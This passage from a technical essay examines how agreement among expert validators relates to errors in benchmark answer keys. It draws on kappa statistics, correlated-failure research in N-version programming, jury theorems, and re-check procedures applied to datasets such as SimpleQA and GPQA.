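| 99% | 90.5% | 0.14 | 0.89 |

A kappa cut-off of 0.6 would narrowly pass these experts on the second pool and fail them on the third, although they are equally competent on both. Pre-screening a pool to remove bad questions can therefore lower kappa. This is a problem mainly for keep-or-reject decisions and for approval of a proposed key. It matters less when experts answer multiple-choice questions blind and the correct options are spread evenly, because no answer is much more common than the others, or when they give free-form answers, because chance agreement is close to zero and kappa is nearly the same as raw agreement.

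Sakib, Haque and colleagues chose AC1 for this reason in *Thinking Like a Botanist* (2026). Three experts checked a sample of 600 images from a set of questions about plant disease, in which more than 90% of the labels were correct. They agreed on 99.3% of disease labels, 93.8% of descriptions of visible symptoms and 96.3% of question-and-answer pairs. The AC1 values were 0.992, 0.937 and 0.960, almost identical to the raw percentages.

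AC1 avoids the collapse, but it can be high even when reviewers are careless. Two reviewers who approve 95% of items at random agree on 90.5% of them, the same as the experts in the table. Their AC1 is about 0.90, while their kappa is 0, which correctly reflects that their decisions didn't depend on the items. When bad items are rare, publishing the full table of decisions is more informative, because it shows how many items the reviewers rejected together and how many they disputed.

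### Conclusions that rest on an alpha of 0.42

Agreement is sometimes low because of the task itself. Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2025), in *CleanPatrick*, looked for faults in a public collection of 16,577 photographs of skin disease. Medical crowd workers cast almost 500,000 yes-or-no votes on whether images were off-topic, were near-duplicates of others, or had a clearly wrong diagnosis. Three dermatologists then judged a sample of 400 items for each type of fault.

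The dermatologists reached an alpha of 0.91 on near-duplicates, 0.60 on off-topic images, and only 0.42 on wrong diagnoses. The interval for off-topic images was wide, from 0.20 to 0.85, because such images were rare. A majority of the dermatologists agreed with the crowd's labels on 96% of items for both near-duplicates and off-topic images, but on only 67% for wrong diagnoses.

Gröger and colleagues kept the diagnosis labels and tested whether the disagreement changed their comparison of programs that search for labelling errors. They left out one dermatologist at a time, relabelled the 400 images using the other two dermatologists' judgements, and scored the programs again. A program called SelfClean came first with all three dermatologists and in each of the three repeats. Its score, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen wrong label above a randomly chosen right one, ranged from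 55.8% to 59.6%. Guessing would score 50%.

This test was less demanding than it may appear. The published counts imply that all three dermatologists flagged 25 images as clearly wrong and exactly two flagged another eight. For alpha to be as low as 0.42, there must be roughly 75 more that only one dermatologist flagged. The majority label already ignored these lone flags. When one dermatologist was left out, a tie between the other two counted as no error, so at most seven of the 400 labels changed. Some of the 75 may well have been real errors that only one specialist noticed.

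A second test drew new panels at random from the three dermatologists, with repeats allowed, and new samples from the 400 images. SelfClean still had the highest average score, at 56.2%, and a program called NoiseRank still had the lowest, at 44.8%. But their 95% intervals (43.5% to 67.2% and 34.3% to 53.3%) overlap, and both include 50%. The order of the programs seems fairly stable, although 400 images and three specialists are too few to establish it.

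The estimated number of wrong labels was less stable. Gröger and colleagues had used the dermatologists' judgements to decide how strong the crowd's evidence must be before an image counted as mislabelled. When they recalculated that threshold with resampled panels, the number of mislabelled images ranged from about 5,300 to 6,500, or 32% to 39% of the collection. This difference hardly matters for comparing programs but is large for estimating residual key error, so an alpha of 0.42 may be tolerable for the first use but not the second.

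### From kappa to accuracy

In the simplest case, we can convert kappa into an error rate. Suppose that each question has two possible answers, that both are correct equally often, and that each of two experts is right with probability *p*, whichever answer is correct. Suppose also that their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

p_o = *p*² + (1 − *p*)²

Each expert gives each answer half of the time, so p_e = 1/2. Putting these values into the formula for kappa gives

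kappa = 2p_o − 1 = (2*p* − 1)²

and therefore *p* = (1 + √kappa) / 2. Among the questions on which they agree, the share with a wrong answer is (1 − *p*)² / p_o.

| Kappa | Accuracy of each expert (*p*) | Both experts agree | Wrong among agreed questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 97.4% | 95% | 0.07% |
| 0.8 | 94.7% | 90% | 0.3% |
| 0.667 | 90.8% | 83% | 1.0% |
| 0.6 | 88.7% | 80% | 1.6% |
| 0.4 | 81.6% | 70% | 4.8% |

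If four options are equally common and mistakes are spread evenly among them, a kappa of 0.8 corresponds to an accuracy of about 92%, and about 0.2% of agreed answers are wrong.

The figures in the last column apply only if the builder also removes every question on which the experts disagree. If the builder instead accepts the whole batch because kappa reached 0.8, and uses one expert's answers as the key, about 5.3% of the keys will be wrong rather than 0.3%. Rejecting a batch because its kappa is too low can do as much harm by discarding correct keys. At a kappa of 0.55, two experts would still agree on about 78 of 100 questions and be right on about 76 of those. A batch cut-off of 0.6 would discard all 76, whereas removing only the questions on which the experts disagree would keep them.

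All of this assumes that the experts' mistakes are independent. Shared mistakes count as agreement, so they raise kappa while making the key worse. If two experts are each right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, kappa is 0.64 and 1.2% of their agreed answers are wrong. If they share half their mistakes, both are wrong on 5% of questions, they agree on 90%, and kappa rises to 0.8. The conversion would then give an error rate of 0.3% among agreed answers, but the true rate is 5.6%. If they share all their mistakes, kappa is 1 and 10% of the key is wrong.

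*InsClaimBench* allows a rough check because its experts' answers can be compared with reference labels. The two pairs of experts had kappas of 0.822 and 0.805, which imply that each expert was right about 95% of the time. On average, the experts matched the reference on 94.0% of the rule judgements. That part of the conversion therefore works quite well, even though "true" was the more common answer.

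The conversion underestimates joint error. With only two possible answers, exactly one expert contradicts the reference whenever a pair disagrees. The pairs disagreed on an average of 8.6% of judgements, which accounts for 4.3 percentage points of the average expert's 6.0% mismatch rate. The other 1.7 points must come from judgements where both experts contradicted the reference. That is about 1.9% of the judgements on which they agreed, around six times the 0.3% that the conversion predicts.

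Some of these may not be the experts' mistakes. A language model wrote the claims to fit the reference labels, and it may have written some that didn't fit, which both experts then read correctly. Each claim also appeared in about ten versions with mostly the same facts, so a single shared misreading could count many times. Kappa can't distinguish between these explanations, because a joint mistake goes into the same cell of the two-by-two table as a correct agreement.

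## How agreeing experts can be wrong together

If experts make their mistakes independently, they rarely agree on a wrong answer, and simple arithmetic gives the error that remains in the answer key. But if some questions lead most experts to the same wrong answer, the error can be many times larger, and adding more experts may barely reduce it.

### Independent mistakes

Suppose that *k* experts answer a question with *m* options blind, and the builder keeps the question only if they all agree, using their answer as the key. The question writer can be one of the *k* experts if they are as accurate as the others. Each expert is right with probability *p* on every question, and mistakes are spread evenly over the *m* − 1 wrong options.

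All *k* experts are right with probability *p*ᵏ. One expert picks a particular wrong option with probability (1 − *p*)/(*m* − 1), so all *k* pick that option with probability [(1 − *p*)/(*m* − 1)]ᵏ. They could agree on any of the *m* − 1 wrong options, and multiplying by that number gives

chance of wrong agreement = (1 − *p*)ᵏ / (*m* − 1)ᵏ⁻¹

The residual key error is the wrong share of all agreement:

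*e* = wrong agreement / (wrong agreement + *p*ᵏ)

With *p* = 0.8 and four options, two experts agree on a wrong answer 0.2²/3 = 1.33% of the time and on the right one 64% of the time. That makes *e* 1.33/65.33, or 2.0%. Three experts agree on a wrong answer 0.2³/9 = 0.089% of the time and on the right one 51.2% of the time, which makes *e* 0.17%.

| Accuracy of each expert (*p*), four options | *e* with two experts | *e* with three | *e* with five |
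|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.4% | 0.02% | almost 0 |
| 0.8 | 2.0% | 0.17% | 0.001% |
| 0.6 | 12.9% | 3.2% | 0.16% |

At *p* = 0.8, each further expert who agrees divides the odds of a wrong key by 12. The error also depends on the number of options, *m*. On a true-or-false question, the same two experts would leave *e* at 5.9%. For free-form answers, *m* is in effect very large, so the formula gives an *e* close to zero.

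If experts make mistakes independently, adding a third or fourth expert would make almost any key nearly perfect. Software engineers tested the assumption of independence in the 1980s.

### Twenty-seven programs that failed together

Engineers who need very reliable software sometimes have several people write the same program separately, run all the versions and take the majority's output. This method, called N-version programming, relies on agreement as an answer key does. It was mostly limited to safety-critical systems because of its cost, but The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) describes new experiments now that language models write programs cheaply.

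In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986), students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students agreed not to discuss the work, and each program had to pass 200 test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million further cases and compared the results with those of a separate, heavily tested program.

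Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99.03% of the cases. But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times. If failures were independent, the individual failure rates would imply about 127 such cases, a tenth of the number observed. The ratio was much larger for some pairs. A program from one university failed 2,297 times and one from the other failed 936 times. They failed together on 325 cases, compared with about two expected if their failures were independent.

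Some of the faults came from shared misconceptions. More than one programmer tested whether three points lie on a straight line by checking for an angle of zero, forgetting that 180 degrees also qualifies. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at a computer's limited precision. Knight and Leveson attributed both faults to gaps in the programmers' knowledge, since the specification was clear. Experience gave no obvious protection, as the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others.

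Supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The programs were short, most of the programmers had little professional experience, and Knight and Leveson did not claim that other applications would give the same result. The experiment also counted a joint failure whenever two programs were both wrong, even if their outputs differed, whereas the agreement rule for an answer key drops a question when two experts give different wrong answers.

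Joint failures don't require programmers to communicate or to share a misconception. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, assumed only that some inputs are harder than others. For each input, some share of all the programmers who might have written the program would get it wrong. Two programmers picked at random work separately, but they face the same hard inputs. The chance that both fail on a randomly chosen input is

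(average failure rate)² + variance of the failure rate across inputs

Failures are therefore independent only when every input is equally hard. The same identity, applied to right answers instead of failures, explains why two-validator yields are higher in mixed pools.

Programs can fail together much more often than independence predicts when nearly all the failures fall on a few inputs. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, programs failed on one input in 5,000 on average, and about 99% of inputs caused no failures. A majority vote would need 17 versions to bring its failure rate below one in a billion, whereas five would be enough if failures were independent. Eckhardt and Lee had no data for estimating how difficulty varies between inputs, so the figure of 17 only illustrates how large the effect could be.

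### A pool with trap questions

A trap question is one that draws most experts to the same wrong answer. The worked numbers from here on use an invented pool of 1,000 four-option questions, of two kinds:

- On 900 ordinary questions, each expert is right 85% of the time and picks each of the three wrong options 5% of the time.
- On 100 trap questions, each expert picks the trap answer 70% of the time, the right answer 20% of the time, and each of the other two options 5% of the time.

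Experts answer each question without seeing or influencing one another's choices. Their average accuracy is 0.9 × 85% + 0.1 × 20% = 78.5%.

With a rule that requires two experts to agree, the pool divides as follows:

- Ordinary questions with the right key: 900 × 0.85² = 650.25
- Ordinary questions with a wrong key: 900 × 3 × 0.05² = 6.75
- Trap questions with the right key: 100 × 0.2² = 4
- Trap questions with the trap answer as key: 100 × 0.7² = 49
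- Trap questions with another wrong key: 100 × 2 × 0.05² = 0.5

The rule keeps about 711 questions. About 56 of them have wrong keys, so *e* is 56.25/710.5 = 7.9%. Replacing the squares with third or fifth powers gives the figures for three or five experts who must all agree.

| | Two experts | Three experts | Five experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions, right key | 650.3 | 552.7 | 399.3 |
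| Ordinary questions, wrong key | 6.8 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Trap questions, right key | 4.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Trap questions, wrong key | 49.5 | 34.3 | 16.8 |
| Questions kept | 711 | 588 | 416 |
| Residual key error *e* | 7.9% | 5.9% | 4.0% |
| *e* from the independence formula, *p* = 0.785 | 2.4% | 0.2% | 0.002% |

The extra experts remove nearly all the scattered mistakes on ordinary questions, but they have much less effect on the traps. With each added expert, 70% of the trap errors and 85% of the correctly keyed ordinary questions remain. The odds of a wrong key therefore fall by only about 18% per expert, while the independence formula implies a fall of more than 90%. To bring *e* below 1%, the builder would need 13 experts to agree, and only about 110 of the 1,000 questions would remain.

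Two experts agree on 56 wrong answers in this pool, compared with about 15 if their errors were independent. Part of the difference comes from uneven difficulty, which makes both experts wrong on 84 questions instead of 46, as Eckhardt and Lee's identity predicts. The rest comes from the traps, which concentrate the mistakes on one option. If the mistakes fell evenly on the three wrong options, the experts would choose the same wrong answer on a third of those 84 questions, or 28.

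The share of traps is an assumption, and a smaller share would lower *e*. But even 20 traps in 1,000 questions would leave *e* at 1.2% after three experts agree, compared with 0.08% under the independence formula. Asking for free-form answers wouldn't help much. Even if it eliminated every accidental match, two experts would still agree on about 703 questions, 49 of them with trap answers, and *e* would be 7.0%.

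### Hard questions that pull nobody in particular

Some hard questions aren't traps, because experts who can't work out the answer guess in different directions. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman (2009), in *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models*, modeled this case for text labeling by assuming that annotators always agree on easy items and each flip a coin on hard ones. The coin is a simplification, but in their earlier work on metaphors, some annotators withdrew their own labels when they looked at them again four to eight weeks later.

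Suppose that two annotators sort 1,000 items into two equally common categories and agree on 900. If they guess on hard items as if flipping fair coins, they will agree on about half of them, so the 100 disagreements suggest that about 100 of the 900 agreements, or 11%, are also hard items. Allowing for chance, the share could be as high as 13.8% at 95% confidence, even though kappa is 0.8. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman also applied this method to a published study in which two annotators disagreed on 121 of 992 phrases. Up to 15% of the phrases they agreed on could have been hard items.

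These percentages are the share of agreed items that are hard, not the share with wrong labels. If every hard item has a right answer, a coin flip would find it half of the time, so 11% hard items would mean about 5.6% wrong labels. In the paper's linguistic tasks, a hard item may have no settled answer. Anyone marking a test still needs to know how many such items remain, because a score on them depends on luck.

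Adding annotators is very effective when they label hard items by coin flip. Beigman and Beigman Klebanov (2009) point out in *Learning with Annotation Noise* that a second annotator exposes about half of the hard items. With a third, about 850 agreed items remain in the example, of which at most 7.7% are hard at the same confidence level. Five fair coins all match only one time in 16. If five annotators agreed on 660 of 1,000 items, at most 5% of those would be hard, making them a cleaner set than the 900 on which two agreed.

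This reasoning assumes that the coins are close to fair. On a trap question, which is a hard item that draws experts to the same wrong answer, every expert's coin is biased towards that answer. If each coin lands on the wrong answer 90% of the time, two experts agree on 82% of such items and five all agree on 59%. Because the experts disagree less often than they would with fair coins, a builder who assumes fair coins will infer that there are few hard items among the agreed answers when there are many.

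### When more experts make the key worse

In the running example, each additional expert lowers *e* a little. This changes if experts are more consistent on the traps than on the ordinary questions. Suppose they are right on 80% of the 900 ordinary questions, and on the 100 traps they choose the trap answer 95% of the time and the right answer otherwise.

| | Two experts | Three experts | Five experts |
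|---|---|---|---|
| Right keys kept | 576 | 461 | 295 |
| Wrong keys kept | 102 | 87 | 77 |
| Residual key error *e* | 15.1% | 15.8% | 20.8% |

A second expert is worth having, since one expert's answers alone would be wrong on 27.5% of the pool. After that, each added expert reduces the number of right keys faster than the number of wrong ones, because 95% of the trap errors remain but only 80% of the correctly keyed ordinary questions do. Once the scattered mistakes are gone, *e* rises with every added expert whenever experts are more likely to fall for a trap than to answer an ordinary question correctly.

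A pull of 95% is extreme, but on a very hard set a weaker pull can meet the condition. If experts are right on only 60% of the ordinary questions, traps that draw 65% of experts to the same wrong answer are enough. Requiring more unanimous votes in response to low accuracy may therefore make the key worse.

Under a majority rule, if more than half of all experts choose the trap answer, a larger panel is more likely to choose it too. In the running example, with its original figures of 85% and 70%, a two-of-three rule keeps 955 questions with *e* at 10.4%. A three-of-five rule keeps 969 with *e* at 9.0%, and a four-of-seven rule gives about the same error. With still larger panels, *e* climbs slowly towards 10%, as the majority comes closer to getting every ordinary question right and every trap wrong.

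Eckhardt and Lee found that adding software versions to a majority vote can make it less reliable. In one of their examples, the failure rate was lowest with seven versions and rose when they added more. In another, 60% of programmers failed on the same small set of inputs, and a single program was more reliable than any majority vote.

Political theorists study a version of the same problem in voting. Under the Condorcet jury theorem, if voters are independent and each is right more often than wrong, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. Krishna Ladha extended the theorem to correlated votes in *The Condorcet Jury Theorem, Free Speech, and Correlated Votes* (1992). According to Kaniovski, the common conclusion of this research is that the theorem still holds when the correlation is low, though how low it must be depends on the model.

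Votes can be correlated even if jurors never confer, for the reason Eckhardt and Lee gave. In an example from *Jury theorems*, guilt is easier to recognise than innocence, so jurors tend to be right together when the defendant is guilty.

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call the independence premise "notoriously violated" and prove a weaker theorem, in which large crowds are better than small groups but remain fallible. In the running example, the three-of-five rule does better than two of three, but no panel, however large, will get majority-vote error much below 9%. Their conclusion doesn't carry over to unanimous rules, which discard questions on which experts disagree and can discard sound questions faster than flawed ones.

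### Where joint errors come from

Experts can make the same mistake because they learned it from the same books. For many years, introductory textbooks wrongly explained the lift on an aircraft wing by claiming that air flowing over the longer upper surface must speed up to rejoin the air below at the trailing edge. The two streams don't have to meet. If a question asked why the upper stream is faster and included this explanation among the options, a writer and two validators who had all learned it as students could easily choose it. Knight and Leveson let their programmers consult any reference they liked, reasoning that separate companies would also use the same books.

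Showing validators the writer's answer creates joint errors that blind answering would have prevented. Suppose that, in the running example, one validator sees the writer's answer, accepts it half of the time without working out their own, and otherwise solves the question as if blind. The pair now agrees on 855 questions instead of 711, and *e* doubles from 7.9% to 15.9%. Trap questions account for some of the increase, but wrong keys on ordinary questions also rise from about seven to 71, because the validator now approves many of the writer's random slips.

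Experts can also choose the same option without checking what makes it correct. Suppose three of the four options in a physics question have the wrong units. Every validator can pick the fourth by elimination, even if its numerical factor is wrong and none of the options is correct. Agreement reached this way provides no evidence about the numerical factor, even when the fourth option is right and the key is therefore correct.

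Something similar happened with a GPQA question about Kraus operators, which describe how a noisy process changes a quantum state. The question wrongly referred to the operators of a state, when they belong to the process. The first validator liked the question, admitted a careless mistake, and accepted the writer's answer, adding that a solver could have found it by eliminating options that failed certain general conditions. The second validator pointed out the faulty wording, but only after the single round of revision.

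David Rein, who built GPQA with colleagues at NYU, guessed that experts rarely agree for a wrong reason, but nobody had measured how often it happens. The only method he could suggest was for writers and validators to go through each question together and compare their reasoning. A partial check that takes less work is to collect a short derivation with each blind answer, to see which answers came from elimination.

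### A similar expert or a different one

If experts share a mistake, another expert with the same training will probably make it too. Someone who learned the subject differently, or a method that reaches the answer in a different way, may not. In the running example, the builder could add any of the following as a third vote on the 711 questions where two experts agree.

| Third vote | Right on ordinary questions | Right on traps | Picks the trap answer | Questions kept | *e* |
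|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert with similar training | 85% | 20% | 70% | 588 | 5.9% |
| Expert with different training | 80% | 65% | 20% | 533 | 1.9% |
| Numerical simulation | 75% | 75% | 8% | 495 | 0.9% |

Both experts in the table have the same average accuracy, 78.5%, but the one with different training leaves about a third as much error. Adding this expert also works better than adding three similar ones, since five similar experts leave *e* at 4.0% and keep only 416 questions. The simulation is less accurate overall than either expert, but it removes the most wrong keys because the traps don't bias it towards the trap answer.

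Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, developed the theory behind this comparison with a model in which teams can use different methods. An input that is hard for one method may be easy for another. The chance that two programs both fail is the product of their average failure rates plus the covariance between their methods' failure rates across inputs. If both programs use the same method, the covariance is the variance of that method's failure rate, which can't be negative. For different methods it can be zero or even negative, and when it is negative the programs fail together less often than independent programs would.

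In the running example, the two experts with similar training are both wrong on 8.4% of questions. One of them and the expert with different training are both wrong on 5.5%, close to the 4.6% expected if their errors were independent. The covariance of their errors is still slightly positive because the traps are harder than ordinary questions for both experts.

The gain depends on the new expert avoiding the trap, and a different employer or university doesn't guarantee that. All the common faults in Knight and Leveson's preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities. The 180-degree mistake, for instance, came from listing the cases incompletely, which a student anywhere could do. A validator who tested each formula on a few sets of points, including some with the middle point between the other two, would have had a much better chance of finding the mistake.

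Training validators may also make them more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a similar tradeoff in programming, where debugging makes each version of a program more reliable but may reduce the differences between versions. If a builder trains all validators on the same worked solutions, each will probably become more accurate, but the whole panel will be exposed to any mistake in those solutions.

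## Estimating the remaining error from a random re-check

When two experts agree on a wrong answer, the voting record looks the same as when they agree on a right one. To find out how many wrong keys remain, someone has to examine the kept questions again. A random sample of them is enough to estimate the residual key error *e*, with a margin that depends on the sample size. But if the new experts make the same mistakes as the old ones, the estimate will be too low, and a larger sample won't correct it.

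### The procedure

A re-check has five steps:

1. Draw a random sample from the final set, after all filtering. Questions chosen because they look suspicious would give too high a figure.
2. Give each sampled question to an expert who neither wrote nor validated it and who answers without seeing the key.
3. Compare each answer with the key.
4. Examine every mismatch until its cause is clear. Record it as a wrong key, an ambiguous or unanswerable question, a mistake by the new expert, or a grader error.
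5. Divide the number of wrong keys by the size of the whole sample and report the result with an interval. Report ambiguous questions separately.

The fourth step takes the most judgement. A vote can't settle a mismatch, because at least two people have already agreed on the key and would always outvote the new expert. Someone has to find the mistake in one of the derivations or consult a better source.

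### SimpleQA's third trainer

SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions that OpenAI built to test whether language models give accurate answers. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how it was built. For each question, a paid human annotator, called an "AI trainer", wrote the question and an answer, and linked to a web page supporting the answer. A second trainer then answered the question without seeing the first answer. OpenAI kept a question only if the two answers matched, the second trainer judged that it had a single answer that wouldn't change over time, and the trainers' sources came from at least two different websites.

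A third trainer then answered 1,000 randomly chosen questions from the finished set and matched the key on 94.4%. Wei and colleagues examined the other 56 by hand.

| Cause of the mismatch | Questions out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| The grading program wrongly rejected the third trainer's answer | 15 |
| The third trainer gave an incomplete answer, such as a year without the month | 7 |
| The third trainer contradicted the source they cited | 6 |
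| The question or its key had a real fault | 28 |

Half of the mismatches, or 2.8% of the sample, were therefore real faults. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) rounds this to an error rate of "approximately 3%".

This figure isn't quite *e*, because the most common faults were not plainly wrong keys. Some questions were ambiguous, such as one that asked for the distance between two cities without specifying by road or by air. For others, reputable sources disagreed, as Wikipedia and the History channel's website do about when Richard Nixon retired from the Naval Reserve. Others had more than one right answer. John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce, for instance, was on show at the Pacific National Exhibition in both 2014 and 2015. Wei and colleagues don't give a separate count of wrong keys, but the share they exposed must be below 2.8%.

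The simplest 95% interval for a share *f* found in a sample of *n* questions is

*f* ± 1.96 × √(*f*(1 − *f*)/*n*)

For SimpleQA this gives 2.8% plus or minus 1.0 percentage points. The Wilson interval, which is more reliable when faults are rare, runs from 1.9% to 4.0%. The true range is slightly narrower because the sample covered almost a quarter of the set.

Wei and colleagues add the condition that the grading program never accepted a wrong answer from the third trainer. They had tested this program by reading 300 graded responses, 100 for each of its three verdicts, and disagreed with two of the grades. If both were among the 100 marked correct, a 2% error rate, then about 19 of the third trainer's 944 "matches" would be mismatches that nobody examined.

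### What SimpleQA Verified found

Google researchers later produced a cleaned version with 1,000 questions, *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025). They first removed questions with shared sources, near-duplicates (119 of the original questions were about when Colombian municipalities were founded) and questions whose source websites restrict AI companies' use of their content. They also balanced the topics and answer types, which left 1,218 questions. Next, they compared the keys with the original source pages and with answers from language models that could search the web.

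This comparison removed 101 questions that were clearly ambiguous or had sources that supported different answers. Another 44 failed a test for numerical answers, which allowed a 5% margin around the key. Together, these are 12% of the 1,218 questions. The count doesn't include questions that Haas and colleagues kept after correcting the answer.

The 12% isn't an error rate for SimpleQA, because Haas and colleagues, when choosing between similar questions, preferred those that three leading models had all answered incorrectly, and a wrong key makes that more likely. Still, the count is hard to reconcile with the original estimate of 3%, which would mean about 130 faulty questions in the full set. The comparison removed 145 from little more than a quarter of it. For the total to stay within the upper limit of 4%, fewer than 1% of the other 3,108 questions could be faulty.

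Part of the gap may come from stricter standards, since models that search many pages will find conflicts that one trainer wouldn't come across. But the re-check could also have missed faults. Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the 4,326 questions. A third trainer checking the same fact would often open the same article, and if the article was wrong, all three trainers would agree on the error.

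### Wrong keys that the new expert endorses

When the new expert's answer matches a wrong key, there is no mismatch, so nobody examines the question. In the running example, an invented pool of 1,000 questions with 100 traps, about 711 questions remain after two experts agree, and 56 of those have wrong keys. To calculate how much the missed errors matter, suppose that a third expert with the same tendencies answers all the remaining questions blind.

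| | Questions kept | Third expert disagrees with the key |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions, right key | 650.3 | 97.5 |
| Ordinary questions, wrong key | 6.8 | 6.4 |
| Trap questions, right key | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| Trap questions, wrong key | 49.5 | 15.2 |
| Total | 710.5 | 122.3 |

The third expert disagrees with the key on 122 questions. If someone examines all of them and makes no mistakes, they will find 21.6 wrong keys, or 3.0% of the kept questions. The actual share of kept questions with wrong keys is 7.9%. The re-check exposes 95% of the wrong keys on ordinary questions but only 31% of those on trap questions, where the third expert usually chooses the trap answer too.

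The interval accounts for chance in which questions were sampled, but not for faults that the method can't detect. In a random sample of 200 kept questions, the builder would find about six wrong keys and report an error rate of 3.0%, with an interval from 1.4% to 6.4%, which doesn't include the true value.

The amount of error a re-check exposes therefore depends heavily on the choice of expert. The previous section's expert with different training, who picks the trap answer only 20% of the time, would expose 6.5% instead of 3.0%, and the numerical simulation would expose 7.3%.

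### Correcting for the detection rate

Let *d* be the detection rate, the chance that a re-check notices a wrong key when there is one. If *e* is the true share of wrong keys, the share that the re-check finds will be *f* = *e* × *d* on average. Rearranging gives the correction:

*e* = *f* / *d*

In the running example, the third expert exposes 21.6 of the 56.25 wrong keys, so *d* is 0.38 and the estimated remaining error is 3.0% / 0.38 = 7.9%. If the builder knew only that *d* was between 0.3 and 0.5, the same 3.0% would give an estimate anywhere from 6% to 10%.

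Nobody has published a detection rate for SimpleQA's third trainer. The 2.8% would become 3.5% if the rate was 0.8, and 5.6% if it was 0.5. The question about Lennon's car suggests that 0.5 is plausible for some kinds of fault. If trainers are equally likely to come across either year, the third will match the key half of the time, so the re-check will miss half of such questions. Since detection rates vary between kinds of fault, it's best to estimate *d* separately for wrong keys and ambiguous questions.

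### Measuring the detection rate

The builder can measure *d* by planting errors. They change the key on some sound questions, mix those questions into the sample, and count how many the re-check catches. This works well for reviewers who see the key and are asked to approve it, because it measures how carefully they look.

When the new expert answers blind, planted errors can be badly misleading. Suppose that the builder of the running example replaces the keys of some ordinary questions with a random wrong option. The third expert would disagree with 95% of these false keys, because few people would choose that option. The builder would conclude that *d* is 0.95 and raise the error estimate from 3.0% to only 3.2%, when the true rate is 7.9%. Planted errors have to be as tempting as the real ones. The best candidates are probably wrong keys that earlier validators missed and someone later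 noticed. Even these may be easier to catch than the remaining errors, which no one has noticed yet.

A more direct method is for the builder to take a random sample of the questions on which the new expert and the key agree, and have each answer checked by a more reliable method. In physics, that might mean having one specialist write out a complete derivation with a numerical check and another review it line by line. For Nixon's retirement date, it would mean finding the Navy's own records instead of another encyclopedia.

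In the running example, the third expert agrees with the key on 588 questions, or 82.8% of those kept, and 5.9% of these matches have wrong keys. Adding the two parts gives the true figure:

*e* = 3.0% + 82.8% × 5.9% = 7.9%

Full derivations take a lot of work, so the subsample will usually be small and the estimate rough. If the builder checked 100 matches and found six wrong keys, the interval for the share of matches with wrong keys would run from about 3% to 12%, and *e* could be from about 5% to 13%. Even so, the result would show that the original 3.0% was too low.

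The closest published evidence on detection rates comes from a different task. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) asked medical professionals, medical students and AI researchers to mark factual errors in chatbots' answers to medical questions. Other reviewers then settled 834 disputed passages. In most of these, the annotators disagreed with one another, or a language model reported an error that the annotators had not marked. Judged by the resulting labels, a single annotator had caught only about 20% of the errors.

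If re-checkers of an answer key did no better than these annotators, there would be five wrong keys for every one they found. There is good reason to expect blind re-checkers to do better, because they have to answer a single question themselves, while the annotators were looking for mistakes in long, mostly correct answers. The annotators' task was more like approving a worked solution, so the figure is a reason to distrust re-checks in which the checker only reads and approves a solution.

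The 20% is uncertain. Cecil and Freedman had reviewers look only at passages where some signal pointed to an error, so mistakes that everyone overlooked still count as correct text, which makes the annotators look better than they were. Other parts of the review could have made them look worse. The reviewers read comments about the suspected error before their final decision, and they sometimes counted faults, such as missing information, that the annotators had not been asked to mark. The reviewers also disagreed with each other. Two medical experts reviewing the same passage gave the same verdict 81% of the time, and two fact-checkers did so 67% of the time.

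### How many questions to re-check

Suppose a re-check of 100 questions finds no wrong keys. If 3% of the set's keys were wrong and the re-check detected every wrong key in the sample, the chance of this result would be 0.97¹⁰⁰ = 4.8%. A clean sample of 100 therefore only rules out error rates above about 3%, at 95% confidence. In general, if a re-check of *n* questions finds no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/*n*.

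When the sample does contain wrong keys, the Wilson interval is

[*f* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*f*(1 − *f*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

with *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence. The following limits assume that the re-check catches every wrong key in the sample.

| Questions re-checked | None found | 2% found | 8% found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | up to 5.8% | 0.4% to 10.5% | 3.2% to 18.8% |
| 200 | up to 1.5% | 0.8% to 5.0% | 5.0% to 12.6% |
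| 1,000 | up to 0.3% | 1.3% to 3.1% | 6.5% to 9.9% |

Re-checking 50 random questions is enough to detect a very high error rate, but not to show that a set is free of errors. With 200 questions, a builder can usually tell an error rate of 2% from one of 8%, although their confidence intervals overlap very slightly at about 5%. Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many questions.

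If the re-check misses some wrong keys, every limit in the table must be divided by *d*. At the running example's detection rate of 0.38, finding no wrong keys in 100 questions gives an upper limit of almost 8% on the error rate, instead of 3%. The same correction applies when the sample is the entire set. Sampling error is then zero, but the third expert in the running example would still report 3.0%.

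Spending on a better check may therefore reduce the uncertainty more than spending on a larger sample. One expert validation cost $25 for GPQA. At that price, blind answers to 200 questions would cost $5,000, and blind answers to 1,000 would cost $25,000, not counting the cost of examining mismatches. A builder who can afford to re-check 1,000 questions might learn more by re-checking 400 and spending the remaining money on full derivations for some of the answers that matched the key.

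### Sampling agreed and disputed items separately

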